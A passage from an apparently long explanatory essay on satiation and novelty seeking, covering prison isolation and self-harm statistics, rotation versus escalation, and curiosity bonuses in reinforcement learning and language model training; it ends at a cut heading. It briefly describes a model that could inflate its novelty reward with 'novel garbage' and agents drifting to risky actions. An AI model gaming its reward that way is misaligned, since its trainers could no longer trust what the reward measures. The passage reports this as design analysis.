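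Comparing different kinds of solitary confinement helps separate the effects of monotony from those of punishment. Prisons isolate people as punishment, but also for their own protection or for administrative reasons, such as failing to adjust to life among other prisoners. Giguère and colleagues describe an earlier meta-analysis which found that administrative confinement increased anxiety but had no effect on self-harm. They also describe a survey in Louisiana's prisons, where the odds of self-harm were 1.97 times as high among 347 people in disciplinary confinement as among 170 people isolated for other reasons. Both groups were isolated, so isolation alone can't explain the difference. Disciplinary confinement may be harder to bear, or prisons may punish people who were already more likely to harm themselves.

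In the Louisiana survey, each 90-day stay in disciplinary confinement raised the odds of later self-harm by 3 per cent. Four such stays, about a year, would raise the odds by roughly 13 per cent. If the need for stimulation kept growing in people in solitary until they did something drastic, a year there should have raised the odds more. But the survey could not include people who had already left solitary because of their injuries, so it may underestimate the effect of long stays.

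New York later stopped using solitary confinement for adolescents. *Assessing the Association of Solitary Confinement Ban With Adolescent Self-Harm* found self-harm in 106 of 2,503 adolescent jail stays before the ban (4.2 per cent) and in 71 of 2,100 afterwards (3.4 per cent). The paper reports a significant fall, but by a standard test, a difference this large would occur by chance 13 per cent of the time. The number of separate acts fell more clearly, from 171 to 105, although some adolescents harmed themselves repeatedly. After adjustment, the risk of self-harm was 1.51 times as high for those who experienced solitary, a much weaker link than in the earlier study. Most of the self-harm continued after the ban, so solitary can't have been its main cause among adolescents.

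Loneliness may contribute to self-harm even outside solitary confinement. *Environmental risk factors for self-harm during imprisonment* (Stephenson, Harris and colleagues, 2025) followed 82 men for their first three months in a London prison where most prisoners shared a cell. Those who spent time in a single cell had 4.3 times the odds of harming themselves, though the sample was so small that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.06 to 18. The prison also gave some men single cells because they were ill or it considered them violent, which could explain part of the difference.

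The same study provides a small test of whether new surroundings help. The odds of self-harm were 1.83 times as high for each additional change of cell and 1.52 times as high for each new cellmate. If these men had mainly lacked novelty, a new room or companion should have helped. But Stephenson and colleagues did not record whether the moves came before or after the self-harm, and staff may move a man because he has hurt himself or quarrelled with his cellmate.

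## Rotation among familiar options or escalation to stronger ones

Someone tired of a record may go back to one they have not heard for a while, which is rotation. They may put on a more intricate piece at the same volume, which adds complexity but not intensity. Or they may turn the volume up until it hurts, which is escalation.

### How many familiar options are enough

Suppose an agent has N options and uses one in each period, say one a day. After using an option, it needs R periods away from it before its interest returns. If the agent goes through its options in a fixed order, each one rests while the agent uses the other N − 1. The rotation can therefore last for ever if

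N − 1 ≥ R

If an agent rotates among ten options, each one rests for nine periods between uses. When an option needs only six periods to recover (R = 6), the agent always has something interesting to choose. With R = 20, it needs 21 options. If it has only ten, it uses them all in ten periods and then finds nothing interesting for eleven, until the first one recovers. If interest never recovers, ten options last ten periods in any order, and after that only a new option will interest the agent.

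Whether the agent escalates during such an empty stretch depends on how much it values rest.

In *Blocking Bandits*, Basu, Sen and colleagues (2019) study this problem when some options need longer rests than others. They prove that, under a common assumption in computer science, no reasonably fast method can find the best order in every case. But always using the best option that has rested enough earns at least 63 per cent of the best possible reward in the long run.

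The simple rule can lead an agent to take risks that planning would avoid. Suppose an agent has two favourites worth 1 each, which need three periods of rest after each use, and a filler worth 0.9, which needs one. It can also take a risky action worth 0.5 at any time. An agent that follows the simple rule uses both favourites, then the filler, then the risky action, and earns 3.4 every four periods. An agent that plans ahead uses the filler after each favourite, earns 3.8 and never takes the risky action. The first agent takes the risk because it used up its favourites too quickly, not because it likes risk more. The example is similar to one that Basu and colleagues use, except that their last option is worth nothing.

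Rotation also makes an agent try options it would otherwise ignore, because its favourite is resting. This helps a program learn what the other options are worth. Basu and colleagues call it "free exploration", though it is free only if none of those options does lasting harm.

Interest usually fades and returns gradually rather than switching off and on. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (2020) treats satiation as a level that rises with each use and otherwise changes gradually, with some randomness. Leaving out the randomness, suppose each use adds 5 to an option's level, a fifth of the level wears off each period, and the option is worth 10 minus the level. If an agent alternates between two options, each is eventually worth only 1.1 when its turn comes, so the risky climb from the earlier example, worth 4, becomes the better choice. With three options in rotation, each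 is still worth at least 4.7 at its turn, and with ten, at least 9.4, so the climb never becomes the best choice.

### How quickly interest comes back

For people, R varies widely. *Desire over Time* (Redden, 2015) describes an experiment in which people ate the same macaroni cheese once a week for five weeks without tiring of it. If other dishes work the same way, seven would be enough for dinner every night. In another experiment, people heard the chorus of a favourite song 20 times, and their enjoyment of it had barely recovered three weeks later.

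Short breaks can be enough to keep a familiar option enjoyable if people take them early. Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein (2011), in *Is variety the spice of life?*, had 106 people listen to nine songs. Some heard their favourite nine times, while others heard a random mix of their top three. People enjoyed the mix more when the songs played back to back, but they enjoyed the single favourite more when there was a minute between songs. With those breaks, their enjoyment of the favourite did not fall significantly over the nine plays.

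People often fail to foresee that a break can restore their enjoyment of something familiar. In a second experiment, 70 students chose ten pieces of classical music, either all in advance or one at a time. When there were two-minute breaks between pieces, those who chose in advance picked more variety and enjoyed the music less than those who chose as they went. A bored person may therefore look for something new when a short break would have made the old thing enjoyable again.

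Memory also affects recovery. Redden reports that people tire more of something when an altered clock makes them think they had it more recently. In *Variety Amnesia* (Galak, Redden and Kruger, 2009), recalling other things they had consumed helped people recover. Scientific American's *Mixing memory with reality can bring pleasure to the routine* describes one of the experiments, which tested people three weeks after they had heard a favourite song 20 times. People regained more of their enjoyment if they first recalled other songs they had heard in those three weeks. A program that counts every visit over its lifetime cannot recover in this way, but one that restarts its count in each episode regains its interest at once.

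ElliQ, a commercial companion robot for elderly people, offers a practical test of rotation. It has about 150 activities, and its makers set a minimum gap before it can suggest the same one again. *Learning User Boredom Constraints in Sequential Recommender Systems* (Zvi and Kaminka, 2026) describes a trial in which a learning program chose among the activities whose gap had passed. The 34 users accepted 61 per cent of its suggestions after two weeks and 68.9 per cent after eight. The acceptance rate rose because the program was learning their tastes, but users evidently did not tire of a fixed list within two months. Users also differ in the gap they need, since some like to draw every day and others twice a week. Zvi and Kaminka have so far tested a method for learning these gaps only in simulation.

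Rotation may still fail later if each use makes recovery slower. Suppose each option's R starts at 6 and grows by one with each use. Ten options then keep the agent busy for 50 periods, after which it has idle periods that grow longer. *Modeling User Consumption Sequences* (2016) found that people leave increasingly long gaps between uses of an item before they abandon it for good, and that few items last long. These growing gaps do not prove growing boredom, because the paper's model accounts for them without assuming any.

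Even when rotation succeeds, an agent may use more resources than it would if it got bored and stopped. Redden cites a study in which people ate over 40 per cent more when a four-course meal offered variety. Each food satiated them, but the next one revived their appetite.

### When people turn to something stronger

How long escalation relieves boredom depends partly on how fast people tire of strong experiences, and the evidence on this conflicts. Redden lists strength among the factors that speed up satiation, and cites evidence that people tire faster of strongly sweet or savoury foods. But he also notes that, in classic work on habituation (the weakening of a response to something repeated), responses to stronger stimuli weakened more slowly. Complexity seems to slow satiation more consistently, since an elaborate composition probably stays interesting longer than a simple tune, although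 few researchers have tested this.

*Escalating risk-taking is linked to emotional habituation* (Haj-Ali, Glickman and Sharot, 2025) reports the most direct experiment on escalation. In it, 160 people wore virtual-reality headsets and rode a virtual lift to a plank several hundred feet above the ground. Each person made 15 trips and had 20 seconds each time to walk out on the plank, stand still or do anything else. They rated their anxiety and excitement before each trip.

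On average, people walked farther on later trips, while their anxiety and excitement fell. People whose anxiety or excitement fell faster also went farther sooner (associations of 0.25 and 0.18, respectively). Practice at walking along a plank does not explain the change, because 29 of 30 people walked to the end on their first attempt when the virtual plank was at ground level, compared with 8 of 159 when it was in the air.

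However, the analysis probably exaggerates the trend. It left out each person's trips after they had taken the maximum risk, and a series that stops at its highest point tends to slope upward even if the distances vary at random.

The most extreme option was to step off the plank and experience a virtual fall. Just under half of the participants did this at least once, but few built up to it gradually. About 23 per cent first stepped off during the first third of the experiment, 13 per cent during the second and 9 per cent during the last. Among those who had not yet stepped off, the proportion who did so also fell, from 23 to 17 to 15 per cent. Those who stepped off did so only 1.8 times on average. They may have been curious about the fall and lost interest once they had felt it.

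Haj-Ali and colleagues suggest that people might take more risks as their emotions fade, both because anxiety no longer holds them back and because they may want to recover the thrill. Neither reason requires a wish for novelty. But the far end of the plank was also the part people had not yet visited, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of novelty from the effects of fear and thrill. The results are also correlational, and people who knew they were safe may have lost their fear unusually fast.

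A program with only a novelty bonus doesn't have a fear that could fade or a thrill it could try to recover. But if its designer added a penalty for danger that shrank with repetition, the program could become bolder, much like the people on the plank.

Fear may also last longer than pleasure. In the two experiments in *Letting Go of the Negative, Holding on to the Positive?*, people's reactions to pleasant things faded faster than reactions to unpleasant ones, especially when they were anxious. Someone might then tire of a safe game while still fearing the risky climb, which would make escalation less likely. On the plank, though, anxiety and excitement faded at about the same rate.

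Drug tolerance is a more familiar kind of escalation, in which the same dose has less effect after repeated use, so the user takes more. This concerns reward rather than novelty, because the user usually wants more of the same drug. *Considering the Definition of Addiction* describes satiation in addiction as a short period without urges, which soon return. It also suggests that an addiction can become less satisfying but more dominant if the alternatives lose their appeal even faster. If a drug's value falls from 10 to 6 while that of an evening with friends falls from 5 to 2, the drug goes from being twice as attractive as the evening to three times as attractive. Rotation fails here because the other options have lost their value, even though the person has hardly used them.

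Scores on Zuckerman's sensation-seeking questionnaire, which covers both novelty and intensity, tend to fall from early adulthood onwards. If satisfying a taste for thrills always produced a stronger one, older people should be the keenest on extremes. But age also brings weaker bodies and more responsibilities, so the decline does not show that people seek fewer thrills because they have already had enough.

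### A search that rewards only novelty

Novelty search comes close to the case in which interest never recovers. *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (Lehman and Stanley, 2008) introduced the method, and *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) tested it at length. It is a form of artificial evolution, in which a computer repeatedly copies the best programs in a population with small random changes. Novelty search treats the programs that behave least like what other programs have done as the best, rather than those closest to a goal, as is usual.

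The designer first decides how to describe a behaviour, for example by where a robot ends up in a maze. The novelty of a behaviour x is its average distance from the k most similar behaviours, both in the current population and in an archive of earlier discoveries:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ to μₖ are those similar behaviours. If the three nearest lie 2, 3 and 4 units away, the novelty is 3. Once other robots have ended up 0.5, 1 and 1.5 units away, the novelty falls to 1. The archive keeps old discoveries, so a behaviour that has become familiar stays familiar.

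Lehman and Stanley argue that simple behaviours run out first, and then a program can do something new only by being more complex. They give the example of a two-legged robot that at first does new things by falling over in different ways. After it has tried a few kinds of fall, it has to stay upright to do anything new, and eventually it has to walk. In their experiment, novelty search produced robots that walked an average of 4.04 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres when evolution rewarded distance directly.

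The difference was larger in a maze full of dead ends. In 39 of 40 runs, novelty search produced a robot that could reach the exit. Evolution that rewarded closeness to the exit did so in only three runs, because robots kept getting stuck in dead ends near it.

The move from simple to complex comes partly from NEAT, the method Lehman and Stanley combined with the novelty reward. NEAT starts with small neural networks (the programs that control the robots) and gradually adds parts, so simple behaviours are likely to appear first. The search also did not add complexity just to be complex, since its walking robots needed about 88 connections on average, compared with 273 for robots evolved to maximise distance.

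### Whether complex means extreme

A complex behaviour need not be extreme, and it can be less destructive than a simple one. Walking is more complex than falling over but gentler on the robot, and breaking a vase takes much less skill than making one. An agent that went from simple to complex behaviours might therefore do its most destructive things early. This did no lasting harm in the simulation, because each new robot started afresh after the last one fell, but the first few behaviours a single real robot discovered might destroy it.

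What the search finds depends heavily on what limits it. Lehman and Stanley removed two walls from the maze so that robots could wander into the empty space outside. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs. A robot no longer had to learn to get around walls to reach somewhere new, because it could head off across the open space in a slightly different direction. (Rewarding closeness to the exit worked no better, with 2 successes in 100.)

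In open space, measuring novelty by distance also favours extremes. Suppose earlier robots have stopped at every whole number from 0 to 10 along a line, and novelty is the average distance from the nearest three. A robot that stops at 11 scores 2, while one that stops at 50 scores 41. Stopping at 50 is no more complex than stopping at 11, only much farther out. Lehman and Stanley used squared distances in the maze, which strengthens this effect. If a designer measured how loud, fast or hot a behaviour was, the same formula would favour louder, faster or hotter behaviours until something limited them.

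But if a wall ends the line at 10, the most novel places left are the gaps between earlier stops, and the score shrinks as they fill up. The robot can still stop at 3.5 or 3.25, so the search never strictly ends, but this kind of novelty is hardly drastic. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that the search could keep producing robots that stop in slightly different places long after one has reached the exit.

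Novelty search benefits from limits on what a robot can do, rather than on how much detail the designer records. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) warns that novelty search can perform poorly when the space of behaviours is vast or includes features unrelated to the task. Yet in the enclosed maze, Lehman and Stanley recorded each robot's position 200 times, giving 400 numbers to vary, and the search worked about as well as before. The walls still prevented most combinations of those numbers.

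Forgetting can also keep a search among familiar behaviours. When Lehman and Stanley limited the archive to its 250 most recent entries, old behaviours could become novel again, as in rotation. The search still solved the hard maze in all 40 runs and took about as long as it had without the limit, perhaps because later robots had changed too much to repeat what their ancestors did.

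## How novelty rewards in machines fade and what they add up to

Novelty search scores a whole behaviour against an archive of earlier ones. Most curious agents in reinforcement learning instead get a novelty bonus at each step. The formula the designer chooses for this bonus determines how fast it fades as a state becomes familiar, and whether anything can sustain it.

### Counting visits

The simplest bonus depends on n, the number of times the agent has been in a state. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, mention two common versions:

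bonus = 1/√n or bonus = 1/n

Bonuses of 1/√n and 1/n, where n is the number of visits, are both 1 on the first visit. On the hundredth, the first is 0.1 and the second is 0.01. The square root comes from statistics, where the uncertainty in an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so this bonus is largest where the agent's estimate of a state is still rough. Neither bonus reaches zero. The agent in the first example lost all interest in a thing after 20 looks, but an agent with the 1/√n bonus would still get 0.22 for the twentieth look.

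Counting only works if the agent meets the same state more than once. A camera image almost never repeats exactly, so designers estimate a "pseudo-count" that treats similar states as partly the same. In *Count Counts*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) do this with coin flips. Each time the program visits a state, it flips a coin, records +1 or −1, and trains a neural network to output the recorded number for that state. The network can't predict the flips, so its best output is their average. The square of that average is 1 after one visit, but after 100 visits heads and tails nearly cancel, and it is 0.01 on average. The square therefore estimates 1/n, where n is the number of visits, without the program keeping a tally.

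The program's measure of similarity can be too fine or too coarse. If a clock on the screen makes every second look like a new state, the bonus never fades. The bonus fades before the agent has explored if the program groups too many different states together. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, ran into this second problem when they tried to count a language model's answers to maths problems. Most answers fell into the same or neighbouring categories, so nearly all of them counted as familiar.

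### Prediction error and the noisy television

In 1991, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, list it among the methods that reward prediction error. The agent learns a model of its world, predicts what it will observe next, and gets a bonus for being wrong:

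bonus = (prediction − observation)²

A situation that the model predicts perfectly earns nothing, which is the machine's version of boredom.

Burda and colleagues gave agents this kind of bonus and no task reward in 54 games and simulations. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, the agents learned to score points even though the score didn't count toward their reward. The pattern of bricks became more complicated as an agent knocked more of them out, so the agent kept encountering things it could not yet predict as it progressed.

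A reward for prediction error fades as the agent's model learns, unless the world is random. Suppose an agent watches a fair coin, records heads as 1 and tails as 0, and is rewarded by its squared error. The best possible prediction is 0.5, which gives a reward of 0.25 on every toss. An agent that always predicts 0.5 earns 2,500 over ten thousand tosses and another 2,500 over the next ten thousand, even though it has nothing left to learn about the coin.

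Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, after a thought experiment in which a curious agent finds a television showing static and never leaves. Burda and colleagues tested it by adding a television to a maze of nine rooms that agents had to cross to reach a goal, along with an action that changed the channel at random. The television drastically slowed the agents' learning, though some eventually reached the goal consistently. A model that is too simple, or an agent that can see only part of what is going on, will also leave errors that never shrink, even if the world isn't truly random.

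Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) state the problem as a theorem in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*. In their example, a machine has an alarm that may ring once, at a time the agent cannot know in advance, or never. At the start, the agent must permanently choose one of two modes. One reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then switches off a display. The other keeps the display on, showing random digits and colours whose probabilities the agent already knows. An agent rewarded for surprising observations chooses the display, whatever its discount factor, and permanently gives up the answer about the alarm. An agent with a 1/√n bonus does the same if its reward covers at least 64 steps.

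The noisy television is evidence both for and against the worry about drastic novelty. An agent watching one is never satisfied, but it keeps watching instead of seeking out anything drastic.

### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues tried to remove the randomness by changing what the agent has to predict. Their method, random network distillation, uses two neural networks. The first has random settings that never change, and it turns each observation x into a list of essentially arbitrary numbers, f(x). The second learns to reproduce those numbers, and its output is g(x). The bonus is the size of its error:

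bonus = ‖g(x) − f(x)‖²

The second network predicts the first network's output well for observations like those it has trained on and badly for unfamiliar ones. That output never depends on chance, because the first network always gives the same numbers for the same picture. Burda and colleagues tested the idea with handwritten digits. They trained the second network mostly on zeros, with some examples of another digit. The more of those examples they added, the smaller the network's error on that digit became.

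They then tested the method on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which players rarely score. With only this bonus, agents found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level. Their scores rose when they played with keys and doors but did not stay high. This was local satiation, since these interactions earned little once they became repetitive. An agent that also received the game's points often found 22 rooms.

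The bonus can still persist if the agent keeps seeing new pictures. Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, built a maze in which each piece of wall randomly took one of five colours at every step. With 200 pieces of wall, there would be more than 10¹³⁹ patterns, so the agent would practically never see the same picture twice, even standing still. To solve this, they trained a network to work out which action the agent had taken between two pictures, and measured novelty only by the features this network used. Wall colours do not help identify the action, so they do not affect the novelty measure.

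This does not solve every case. In Burda and colleagues' maze, the television also slowed agents whose features were trained the same way, presumably because the channel changed only when the agent acted, so the picture helped to identify the action.

### Learning progress and information gain

Another remedy is to reward improvement rather than error. Burda and colleagues trace this idea to a second paper that Schmidhuber published in 1991, *Curious model-building control systems*. The simplest formula is

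bonus = error before learning − error after learning

Suppose an agent's reward is the drop in its model's error, and the error on some problem falls from 10 to 6, then to 4, then to 3, where it stays because the rest is noise. The agent gets 4, 2 and 1, and then nothing. Its total reward is 7, and could never have exceeded the initial error of 10. Similarly, once the model has settled on a probability of 0.5 for a fair coin, the agent gets nothing from further flips.

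Forgetting can revive this bonus. Neural networks often lose old skills as they learn new ones. If the error climbs back from 3 to 8, and the designer does not penalize the agent for getting worse, the agent can earn the same 5 points again by relearning. Measuring improvement also takes a lot of computing, which is why Burda and colleagues preferred their random network.

Learning progress can lead an agent towards harder things. Ady and colleagues mention 2007 work by Oudeyer and colleagues in which a robot dog turned to progressively harder situations as it learned. It made little progress on things it had mastered or could not learn, so it would have spent most of its time on things it could learn but had not yet mastered.

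Information gain measures how far an observation changes the agent's probabilities over hypotheses about the world. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the gain an agent can expect from an action as

expected gain = H(next observation) − average H(next observation, if the agent knew which hypothesis was true)

H is entropy, which measures unpredictability in bits. The second term subtracts the noise that would remain even with perfect knowledge. Suppose a coin is either fair or has two heads, and the agent thinks these equally likely. It expects heads with probability 0.75, so the entropy of the first toss is 0.81 bits. If it knew which coin it had, the entropy would be 1 bit for the fair coin and 0 for the two-headed one, an average of 0.5. The first toss therefore offers about 0.31 bits of information about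 the coin. Once the agent knows the coin is fair, both terms are 1 bit and further tosses offer no more information about it.

Caron and colleagues prove that the bonus for information gain fades to zero as observations accumulate. Their proof assumes that the world follows a fixed rule plus random noise, and that the agent's starting beliefs leave room for the true rule. They also calculate that the bonus can fade very slowly. With a moderately smooth rule and two quantities to track, their rate after n observations is n to the power −1/4, so 10,000 observations reduce the bonus to about a tenth. With 20 quantities, the power is −1/22, and 10,000 observations reduce it only to about two-thirds.

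### An agent whose curiosity ends with the answer

All these bonuses reward an agent for reaching a state, so they encourage it to come back, at least until the bonus has faded. A person who has found the answer to a question has no such reason to return. In *Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning*, Ady, Günther and colleagues (2022) built a small agent whose curiosity ends when it is satisfied.

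The agent moves around an 11-by-11 grid that contains no task reward. Whenever it reaches the central square, it becomes curious about a randomly chosen square near the top. A temporary set of values, V_curious, then guides it straight there. When it arrives, the program sets these values back to zero and the agent stops being curious.

The agent also has a lasting set of values, V, which it adjusts after each move from a square x to a square x′ in proportion to

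γ·V(x′) − V(x) − V_curious(x)

V_curious is never positive, so subtracting it adds value to the squares where the agent was curious. In 30 trials of 5,000 steps each, the central square gained the most lasting value, while the squares that held the answers gained little. The agent learned to head more and more directly for the place that made it curious.

Each question ended as it should, and the agent went back for another. This was partly due to the set-up, in which the central square never ran out of questions. The agent could also keep satisfying its curiosity on the same 121 squares indefinitely, so wanting more questions did not require it to go anywhere new.

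### How designers stop the fading

A bonus that fades for good can leave an agent stuck. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues point out that once a state has lost its novelty, the agent has no reason to return, even if the state leads somewhere it has yet to explore. Their agent, Never Give Up, therefore has a memory that the program empties at the start of each episode, such as a new round of a game. Within an episode, the bonus is roughly

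bonus = 1/√(number of similar states so far in this episode)

A state the agent has visited thousands of times in earlier rounds gives it the same initial bonus as a brand-new one, if both are equally new to the current round. The program then multiplies this bonus by a factor between 1 and 5, which is higher for states that are less familiar over the agent's whole life. As the agent gains experience, the factor falls back to 1, which leaves the initial bonus in place.

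Suppose an agent goes through the same 100 states once in each of 1,000 episodes. With a memory that resets every episode and a factor of 1, it earns 100 per episode, or 100,000 in all. With a reward of 1/√n, where n counts visits to a state over the agent's whole life, it would earn only about 6,180. Resetting the memory is an artificial form of recovery. It removes any limit on total reward, but it also lets the agent keep earning reward from familiar states, which weakens the pressure to find something drastically new.

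Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues did not want the bonus to govern the agent's behaviour for ever, so they trained a second way of acting that pursues only the task reward. Other designers combine the two kinds of memory. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) describes a method called NovelD, which rewards an agent only for moving to a state that is more novel over the agent's lifetime than the previous one, and only on the agent's first visit to that state in the episode.

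Designers can also slow the fading without meaning to. In both of their papers, Burda and colleagues keep the bonus on a consistent scale by dividing it by a running estimate of the spread in the agent's discounted bonus totals. If a familiar state earns 10 early in training, an unfamiliar one earns 20, and the spread is 5, the scaled bonuses are 2 and 4. If the bonuses and the spread later shrink to a thousandth of their size, the scaled bonuses are still 2 and 4. The agent is as strongly motivated as before, although it has almost nothing left to learn.

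This happens only if the running estimate forgets old values. An estimate averaged over all of training would stay large because of the early bonuses, so the divided bonus would still fade.

### Curious language models

Since 2025, researchers have used novelty bonuses to train language models. In this training, a model writes several answers to a maths problem, a checker marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. Models tend to settle on a few approaches early, so researchers add the bonus to keep them trying others.

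Zhang and colleagues' coin-flip bonus shrinks over training, but they rescale it within each group of answers to the same problem. They subtract the group's average bonus, divide by the group's standard deviation and keep only positive results. The most unusual answer therefore still gets a positive bonus, however familiar all the answers have become. If four answers have bonuses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the last one gets 1.73, and it gets the same if the bonuses are 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.005.

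Capping the bonus relative to the task reward limits the damage, as does ignoring novelty unrelated to the problem, such as stray code or rare characters. Adding the bonus to DAPO, a standard training method, raised average accuracy on six maths benchmarks from 42.2 to 44.9 per cent.

Dai and colleagues reward answers to which the model assigns a low probability, so the bonus for an approach shrinks as training makes that approach more likely. They also lower the bonus's weight on a schedule during training, so it fades even if much is still unfamiliar to the model. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), most current methods keep such settings fixed.

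*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) takes the opposite approach and measures surprise with a copy of the model frozen at the start of training. An answer that is unusual for the frozen copy stays unusual however often the trained model gives it, so the bonus has no local satiation. The paper recommends the frozen copy because a standard that changed with the model would weaken the push towards variety as training goes on.

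In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) train an "explorer" model with a random-network bonus, then train a separate "student" on the explorer's good solutions. The student, which is the model people will use, never receives the bonus. The explorer gets it only for correct answers, because otherwise it could raise its reward by producing what they call "novel garbage". Over four rounds, they lower the bonus weight from 0.75 to 0.25.

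The student did better at maths than a model trained with DAPO for four times as long. When Punjwani and Goldblum instead added the bonus directly to a single model's training, its answers became more varied but it did worse on general knowledge tests.

The same measurement can also make a model more cautious. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the random-network error as a penalty, so the model avoids unfamiliar responses.

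### What the bonuses add up to

Whether a fading bonus limits an agent depends on both how small the bonus becomes at each visit and the total the agent can collect. The table gives the totals for three versions of the visit bonus. The last one, 1/n², fades faster than the versions designers usually choose.

| Bonus on the nth visit | 100 visits to one state | 10,000 visits to one state | One visit to each of 10,000 states |
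|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√n | 18.6 | 199 | 10,000 |
| 1/n | 5.2 | 9.8 | 10,000 |
| 1/n² | 1.63 | 1.64 | 10,000 |

The first two totals grow without limit if the agent keeps visiting the same state, while the third never reaches 1.65. In Viteri and colleagues' alarm machine, the agent can make only four different observations, but its 1/√n bonuses still add up to infinity while the average per step falls to zero.

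An unlimited total from one state matters less in practice, because any small penalty per visit will end the visits. If the effort of each visit subtracts 0.01 from the reward, the agent stops gaining after 10,000 visits under 1/√n, after 100 under 1/n and after 10 under 1/n². But the agent always earns 1 for reaching a new state, so the same penalty will not stop an agent that can keep finding new ones.

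That is why satiation with individual states doesn't limit the total reward when new states keep coming. All three formulas reduce the reward for returning to the same state, but each gives a total of 10,000 for 10,000 new states. Even an agent that got no reward for repeat visits would receive just as much from a steady supply of new states.

Faster fading also makes the agent willing to go further for something new. Suppose it has visited its present state 100 times, so that staying earns 0.1 a step under 1/√n, 0.01 under 1/n and 0.0001 under 1/n². For simplicity, suppose this bonus fades no further. The agent can also reach a region where every step earns 1, but only by first crossing a stretch of steps that earn nothing. With γ = 0.99, it will cross up to 229 such steps under 1/√n, 458 under 1/n and 916 under 1/n². So the formula that best limits an agent's pursuit of novelty in one place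 also gives it the strongest incentive to leave. A more distant region isn't necessarily more dangerous, though, and this one might be perfectly safe.

### A finite world

The total novelty reward has a limit if the number of states is finite and the bonuses for each state have a finite sum. With 10,000 states and a bonus of 1/n² for the nth visit to each state, an agent can earn at most about 16,450, however long it runs.

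Both conditions matter. Under 1/n, the total reward has no limit even in a world of ten states, although it grows very slowly. Raising the number of visits to each state from 10,000 to 100,000 adds only about 23 to the total. The limit also disappears if the program resets its counts, as Never Give Up does, or if the agent can create new states.

A finite supply of novelty can also be too large for an agent to exhaust. A wall of 100 tiles, each of which the agent can turn to show black or white, has about 10³⁰ patterns. An agent that tried a billion of them every second would need 40 trillion years to see them all. If the designer's formula treats each pattern as a new state, the agent could spend its whole existence turning tiles, which is harmless. But if the formula treats all the patterns as alike, the wall stops being novel after the agent has seen one pattern, and the agent has to find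 novelty elsewhere.

### Discounting

A discount factor limits how much future novelty can be worth to the agent now. If no bonus exceeds 1 and γ is 0.99, the most it can expect is

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100

The limit rises to 1,000 when γ is 0.999, and there is no limit without discounting. Calculating the limit also requires a maximum for each bonus, and prediction errors have no maximum unless the designer sets one.

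Even where the limit from discounting holds, it applies only to the value the agent puts on the future at any one moment. An agent that earns a reward of 1 for finding something new at every step values its future at 100 today. After a million steps, it has collected a million and still values its future at 100. Discounting makes the agent impatient for novelty, but the novelty it has already found never reduces how much it values finding more.

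### The entropy of the starting beliefs

Information gain has a limit of a different kind. At each step, the expected gain equals the entropy of the agent's beliefs beforehand minus the average entropy afterwards. When these differences are added together, everything cancels except the first and last terms:

total expected gain = entropy at the start − average entropy at the end

Entropy over a list of hypotheses is never negative, so the total information an agent can expect to gain cannot exceed the entropy at the start. An agent that begins with 1,000 equally likely hypotheses can expect to gain at most log₂(1,000) bits, or about 10, which is as much as ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions can provide. More time or better equipment for experiments does not raise this limit.

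Total information gain can be finite even when the list of hypotheses is infinite. In Viteri and colleagues' example, the alarm might ring after any number of steps, but the agent considers each possible ringing time half as likely as the one before. Its starting entropy and total information gain are both exactly 2 bits.

The limit applies to the information the agent expects to gain on average, so a single surprise can exceed it. If an agent is 99 per cent sure of something, the entropy of its belief is only 0.08 bits, but it gains 6.6 bits if it turns out to be wrong.

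An agent can also keep refining its estimate of some quantities forever. A coin's chance of landing heads can be any number between 0 and 1, and each hundredfold increase in tosses reveals roughly one more decimal place, or about 3.3 bits. The gain from each toss fades to zero, as Caron and colleagues prove it should, but the total grows without limit, much as the sum of 1/n does. The total also grows without limit in a changing world, such as the one with the slot machine whose payout kept drifting.

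The agent's hypotheses may also leave out the truth. Suppose it believes that a coin lands heads either 40 or 60 per cent of the time, when the coin is fair. Its beliefs will swing between the two forever, and it will collect information gain on every swing.

Finally, the designer has to reward information gained, not just changes in belief. Viteri and colleagues compare an action that reveals four unknown bits at once with one that reveals only three of them, one at a time. If the reward is information gain, the first earns 4 and the second 3. If the reward is the total amount by which the probabilities change, the first earns 1.875 and the second 3, so the agent prefers the second action even though it reveals less.

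Designers have a practical reason not to strictly limit the total novelty bonus. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) concludes that bonuses proportional to immediate information gain make agents explore too little to guarantee near-optimal behaviour. A bonus such as 1/√n, where n is the number of visits, has better guarantees, but its sum over repeated visits grows without limit.

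An agent whose total reward is limited may also never finish collecting it. Suppose the agent with the alarm skips the answer at the start and just listens. After ten silent steps, it puts the chance of a later ring at only about one in a thousand, so it has gained nearly all the information it can expect. But that chance never falls to zero, and each further step offers a little more information. The agent will therefore listen forever unless listening carries a penalty, and even a tiny penalty would eventually make it stop.

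## When curiosity-driven agents avoid danger and when they seek it

None of these bonus formulas contains a term for danger. If an agent has visited a ledge and a lawn equally often, it gets the same bonus for each. Whether a curious agent is careful therefore depends on which places are unfamiliar and what happens after a mistake. Two 2018 papers by overlapping teams seem to support opposite conclusions.

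### Agents that learned not to die

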